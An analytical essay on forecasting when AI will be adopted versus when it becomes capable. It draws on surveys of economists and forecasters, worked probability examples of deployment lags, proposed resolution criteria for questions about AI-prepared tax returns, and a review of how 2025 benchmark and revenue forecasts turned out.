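A pilot that stops despite good results may be held up by approvals or safeguards, even though it looks like the clearest sign of refusal. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two AI tools in a large public school system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need a health referral. The team had an early model within two months, but getting approval and access to collect data at more schools took more than six months longer. The other tool analyzes children's reading aloud for signs that they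 may fall behind. Before wider use, reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a referral procedure, consent rules and a plan for continuing the project under new leaders. Both tools remained in testing or small pilots.

Legara and colleagues conclude that the tools stalled for institutional reasons, not technical ones. All three work at the AI center of the Philippine education department and drew the cases from their own experience, so they aren't neutral judges of how good the tools were. One of their examples also complicates the conclusion. The team needed photographs of children from many more schools to be sure that the measurement tool worked for all of them, but slow approvals prevented this, so the tool's reliability across schools remained unknown.

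## Making separate forecasts and combining them

To separate what AI can do from what institutions will deploy, a forecaster has to estimate each and then combine the estimates. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had several hundred people do something close to this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked them how far AI would advance by 2030, and then what would happen to the American economy if it advanced slowly, moderately or rapidly.

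### Three scenarios for 2030

The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered the survey between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average. About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, and only two of the 69 economists came from a list of famous names that included Nobel laureates.

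Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people had adopted it. An ability counted only if the computing power cost no more than paying a suitable professional for the same amount of time, and if the AI was about as reliable as people who do the task for a living.

| Scenario for the end of 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
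|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading the dishwasher in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Better work than any freelance programmer or paralegal; years of research in months or days; housework and plumbing in any home | 14.0% | 3.3% |

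Each probability is the chance that an expert panel at the end of 2030 would choose that scenario most often. This wording avoids the confusion over vote shares in the first LEAP report, but each answer still combines a forecast of AI progress with a forecast of how the panel will judge it. Respondents also saw an earlier panel's average answers, including 22.3% for rapid progress, which may have influenced their own.

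Economists therefore gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports similar probabilities of 62% for AI experts, 55% for superforecasters and 59% for the public. Yet when economists forecast growth without assuming any scenario, their median was 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, close to the average of about 2.4% a year over the previous five years.

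The two answers are more consistent than they seem. Weighting the growth forecast for each scenario by its probability gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%. Medians don't always combine this neatly, but here they do. Most of the 61.4% comes from the moderate scenario, in which economists expect growth only slightly above its recent rate.

In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI to electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth may expect AI to make up for growth that the country would otherwise lose, so the forecast doesn't mean that AI will add almost nothing.

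Even in the rapid scenario, economists' median forecast for 2045–2049 is growth of 3.5% a year, against 5.3% for AI experts. Economists also expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in early 2025. These would be large changes, but the United States has had similar figures before.

The scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030, but the growth question for the 2020s covers the five years to the *beginning* of 2030. An ability that first appears in the summer of 2030 can't raise growth in 2027. So a low growth forecast for this period is poor evidence that respondents expect a long deployment lag, even though some of them probably imagined AI improving steadily towards the scenario.

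Economists forecast adoption directly, as the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. That share was about 3% in late 2024. Their median forecasts for early 2030 were 8.0% in the slow scenario, 12.9% in the moderate one and 24.2% in the rapid one. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, economists forecast 62% and superforecasters 33%, although both groups were assuming the same AI in 2030.

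### Disagreement about arrival and about effects

Karger and colleagues quote the economist Tom Cunningham, who studied why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so much and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. They assume very different technology. At the low end, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while a forecast that reaches 18% growth assumes that AI will automate all work within twenty. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also puts the question of which jobs AI can automate first in its list of disputed questions.

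Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's conclusion on their own respondents. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, pooled the curves, and measured the variance of the result, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They then divided the variance into four parts. For economists, the shares were:

| Source of the variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Labor force participation, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
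|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about what happens within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about what happens within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

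Most of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Disagreement about how capable AI would affect growth in 2025–2029 accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about whether it will arrive accounts for only 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong, at least about these economists.

The 0.3% is small partly because economists expect average growth to differ by only about one percentage point between the scenarios. It equals the variance in economists' probabilities of rapid progress, multiplied by the square of that difference in growth and divided by the total variance. An economist who thinks rapid progress is 24% likely therefore expects 0.2 points more growth than one who thinks it is 4% likely. If both thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about its likelihood would make their growth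 forecasts differ by two points.

The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only in the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. But economists disagreed most about capability when choosing between those two. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Separating the two scenarios still wouldn't support Cunningham's conclusion for the 2020s, because growth differs by only 0.6 points between them. If economists' probabilities of slow progress have a standard deviation of 30 points, the share attributed to disagreement about arrival rises from 0.3% to about 2%, by a rough calculation.

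The forecasts for 2050 have a bigger problem, because the scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. Two economists who both assume slow progress until 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the method would count the resulting gap in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues have good evidence that economists who assume the same AI in 2030 still disagree about what follows, but much weaker evidence that disagreement about AI's long-run progress hardly matters.

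Another limitation, Karger and colleagues point out, is that each scenario combines software with robots. Someone who pictures brilliant software and clumsy robots may forecast different growth from someone who takes the description literally. In the written explanations, most of those who departed from the scenario did so in this direction, so Karger and colleagues think the effect was small.

Members of the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and their answers fit the main result. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was again 2.5%. The two surveys had different respondents, so the difference isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

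A small pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern. Eight AI forecasting specialists gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The groups also disagreed about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' medians were above 18% for every such event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, and assuming much faster AI progress didn't close this gap.

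Economists may also not fully imagine the AI they are told to assume. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that after two years of work on the economics of AI, he had never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that "things would go bananas". Some respondents may not have asked themselves this either, in which case their forecasts for the rapid scenario would describe a milder one.

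Even if forecasters disagree mostly about effects, not all of that disagreement is about adoption. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives several reasons why forecasts about jobs diverge, including the pace of diffusion, how well AI can substitute for workers, how well firms and workers adapt, and the price of models. A growth forecast combines all of these, so anyone who wants to know how long a forecaster expects the deployment lag to be has to ask about it separately.

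### Adding a lag to a capability date

The simplest way to combine the two parts is to add them:

adoption date = capability date + deployment lag

Both terms are uncertain, so a forecaster needs a probability for each possible date and each possible lag. Suppose she thinks AI will first be able to do a job in 2027 with probability 0.5, in 2028 with probability 0.3 and in 2029 with probability 0.1. She then estimates the lag between that date and the date when a stated share of firms use AI for the job. She gives lags of zero, one and two years a probability of 0.2 each, and the remaining 0.4 covers longer lags, including the possibility that firms never use it.

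| AI becomes able to do the job in | Probability | Lags that allow adoption by 2029 | Probability of such a lag | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.5 | 0, 1 or 2 years | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2028 | 0.3 | 0 or 1 year | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 2029 | 0.1 | 0 years | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Later or never | 0.1 | None | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster thinks the capability is 90% likely by 2029, but adoption is only 44% likely. If she decides that firms are slower than she had thought and halves the probability of each short lag between capability and adoption, her adoption forecast falls to 22% while her capability forecast stays at 90%. Another forecaster who saw only the two adoption figures might conclude that she had become more pessimistic about the technology.

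Her forecasts give a 44% chance of adoption by 2029, because the probabilities have to be combined case by case. Adding her median lag of two years to her median capability date of 2027 would suggest an even chance.

She can also use the two parts to update her forecast when news arrives. If AI can do the job by the end of 2027, the chance of adoption by 2029 rises from 44% to 60%. If another year then passes without adoption, the chance falls to 33%, because only the two-year lag would still be short enough, and it accounts for 0.2 of the remaining 0.6 probability. If AI still can't do the job at the end of 2028, the chance is 10%.

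The lag probabilities should come from similar cases in the same industry where possible, because historical lags vary widely. If an obstacle has a known end date, that date can replace a guess. For example, a port employer under the East Coast dock contract can't use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes before October 2030, so any lag that would end sooner should get a probability close to zero.

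Acemoglu's 4.6% estimate is a real example of combining ability with use, although it involves shares of tasks instead of dates. As Cunningham explains, Acemoglu took the 20% of American tasks exposed to AI, based on scores by Eloundou and colleagues, and multiplied it by the 23% that Svanberg and colleagues found worth automating. But the first figure is more than three years old, and the second is for computer vision, not language models. If 60% of the exposed tasks were worth automating with language models, the result would be 12%.

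The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast for the United States use the same 23% figure. If that figure is too low for language models, all three forecasts are too low for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

### When ability and use affect each other

The 44% is based on the assumption that the lag doesn't depend on when the capability arrives, and there are good reasons to doubt this. If AI can do the job as early as 2027, progress has probably been fast, and even better models may soon help firms deploy the technology. But if the capability arrives that early, firms may not yet have the software, rules or trained staff to use it.

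The next table keeps the average probability of each short lag at 0.2 but lets it vary with the capability date:

| Assumption | Probability of each short lag if AI can do the job in 2027 | Probability of each short lag if it takes longer | Adoption by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date makes no difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 44% |
| An early capability spreads faster | 0.3 | 0.1 | 52% |
| An early capability spreads more slowly | 0.1 | 0.3 | 36% |

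In this example, the dependence moves the forecast by eight points in either direction. Halving the probability of every short lag moves it by 22 points, so a forecaster with limited time should probably work on the length of the lag first.

A skeptic could object that ability and use aren't separate. Customers pay for the computing power that trains the next model, and their use shows developers what to fix. Tax AI's drafts became much more accurate in the weeks after Crete's accountants began correcting them, so deployment helped to create the ability. Capability thresholds also depend on economics. Karger and colleagues count an ability only if it costs no more than a professional's salary, and the price of AI depends partly on how many people buy it. The required reliability depends on how much an error would harm the buyer. On this view, separating ability from use only moves part of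 the adoption question into the definition of ability.

The two questions can have separate answers even though the skeptic is right about the causes. Anyone can test whether a system prepares 95% of a set of returns correctly for less than $20 each without knowing how many firms have bought it, even though sales may have brought the price below $20. A forecaster has to choose the price and the error rate in advance, preferably based on what the current staff cost and how often they make mistakes. If she defines reliability as "good enough for most firms to buy", she turns the capability question into an adoption question.

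The calculation uses the probability of each lag *given* the capability date, which the last two rows of the table supply, so the lag and the date don't have to be independent either. The forecaster can also include the effect of use on ability without circular reasoning, as long as she forecasts in chronological order. Firms' use of AI in 2026 affects what AI can do in 2028, which affects how firms use it in 2030.

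Separating the two forecasts works less well when only deployment can reveal an ability. Nobody could have been sure in 2019 that driverless cars would cope with years of city traffic, because the best test was to put them on the road. The Philippine team with the measurement tool faced the same problem in schools. In such cases, forecasters should expect that the capability question may stay open until institutions have deployed the system.

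### Four questions about tax returns

Two people could agree on every fact and still give different answers to "Will AI prepare most tax returns by 2030?", because the question doesn't specify whose returns, whether an accountant may correct them, or what counts as AI. Ordinary tax software has done the arithmetic on returns for decades, and the program that scored 100% in Han and colleagues' study was ordinary code that GPT-6 had written.

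A US federal individual tax return counts here as prepared by AI if a model reads the taxpayer's documents and fills in a complete first draft. Conventional software may do the arithmetic, and a person may correct the draft afterwards.

| Part | Question | How it resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | By the end of 2029, will an AI system get at least 95% of 500 new test returns entirely right, for no more than $20 each? | Independent accountants write the cases and keep them secret. The simulated clients leave out some facts until the system asks. Nobody may help the system once the test begins. If nobody runs the test, the question is void. |
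| Release | If a system passes, will any American accounting firm be able to buy it by the end of 2029? | Three firms with no connection to the developer order it and get access within 30 days. The version they receive must pass the same test. If no system has passed, the question is void. |
| Permission | At the end of 2029, will federal rules let a firm charge for a return that AI prepared and no professional reviewed? | Yes if a law, regulation or written IRS guidance in force on that date expressly allows it. Silence counts as No. |
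| Use | Will AI prepare more than half of the returns for the 2029 tax year that people file by October 31, 2030? | A survey of 5,000 randomly chosen taxpayers, and of their preparers if they have them. A result between 48% and 52% resolves as ambiguous. |

Some of these rules guard against problems that arose with the Olympiad markets and the question about weakly general AI. For the ability question, someone has to pay for the test in advance, because developers might not run it themselves. For the release question, testers have to use the version on sale, since a developer might sell a cheaper or more restricted one. The use question needs its own survey, which has to include accountants because many taxpayers don't know how their accountants prepared their returns.

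The permission question is close to a capability question, because the IRS might base a rule on error rates. But it can resolve No while every other question resolves Yes, if accountants everywhere use AI but still have to review its drafts.

A forecaster can combine the four answers, but she can't just multiply them. Suppose she puts 90% on ability, 95% on release if a system passes, and 40% on permission. If such a system is on sale, she thinks AI has a 25% chance of preparing most returns with permission and a 10% chance without it. She adds a 4% chance of majority use even if no such system is on sale, because firms can use weaker AI and correct its drafts, as Crete's did. The chance that a system passes and is on sale is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, so the chance of majority use is:

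0.855 × (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.10) + 0.145 × 0.04 ≈ 14%

If a system passes the test tomorrow, her forecast rises only to about 15%, since she already expected one to pass. If the IRS permits unreviewed returns, it rises to 22%. On these numbers, she would learn much more about use in 2030 from news of the rule change than from news of a perfect test score.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

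Comparing past forecasts with results can show which part of a forecast was wrong. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI and expecting rapid progress. They forecast scores on five benchmarks, the revenue of leading AI companies and public concern about technology. The questions use different units, so the last column shows the change the median respondent expected as a percentage of the change that occurred. A perfect forecast would be 100%.

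| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result | Expected change as a share of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
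| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and two were almost exactly right. The SWE-Bench Verified forecast looks a little worse when measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 model scored soon after the survey opened. From that baseline, respondents expected 1.77 times the actual gain.

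The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, came partly from misjudging what companies would disclose. Some respondents thought developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores because the scores might bring unwelcome scrutiny. They may have judged the models' ability correctly and been wrong about disclosure, but it's impossible to separate the two judgments from a single number.

The two questions about the wider world produced larger errors, in opposite directions. Part of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion and that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below $30.4 billion. The respondents had forecast the benchmarks fairly well, so they probably underestimated how much customers would pay for the models rather than how good the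 models would be.

They also greatly overestimated how much the same progress would worry the public. If they had applied a general rule that society reacts more slowly than technologists expect, their forecast of public concern would have been more accurate, but their revenue forecast would have been less accurate.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. The answers to these questions depend on both what a model can do and how its developer chooses to classify it.

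Two questions over one year can't establish that use is harder to predict than ability, and neither question measured deployment directly. Revenue can rise because existing customers pay more, and public concern doesn't measure use. A better survey would pair each benchmark with a measure of the same work in real organizations. For example, respondents who forecast scores on SWE-Bench Verified could also forecast the share of software repairs that companies let AI make without a programmer rewriting them.
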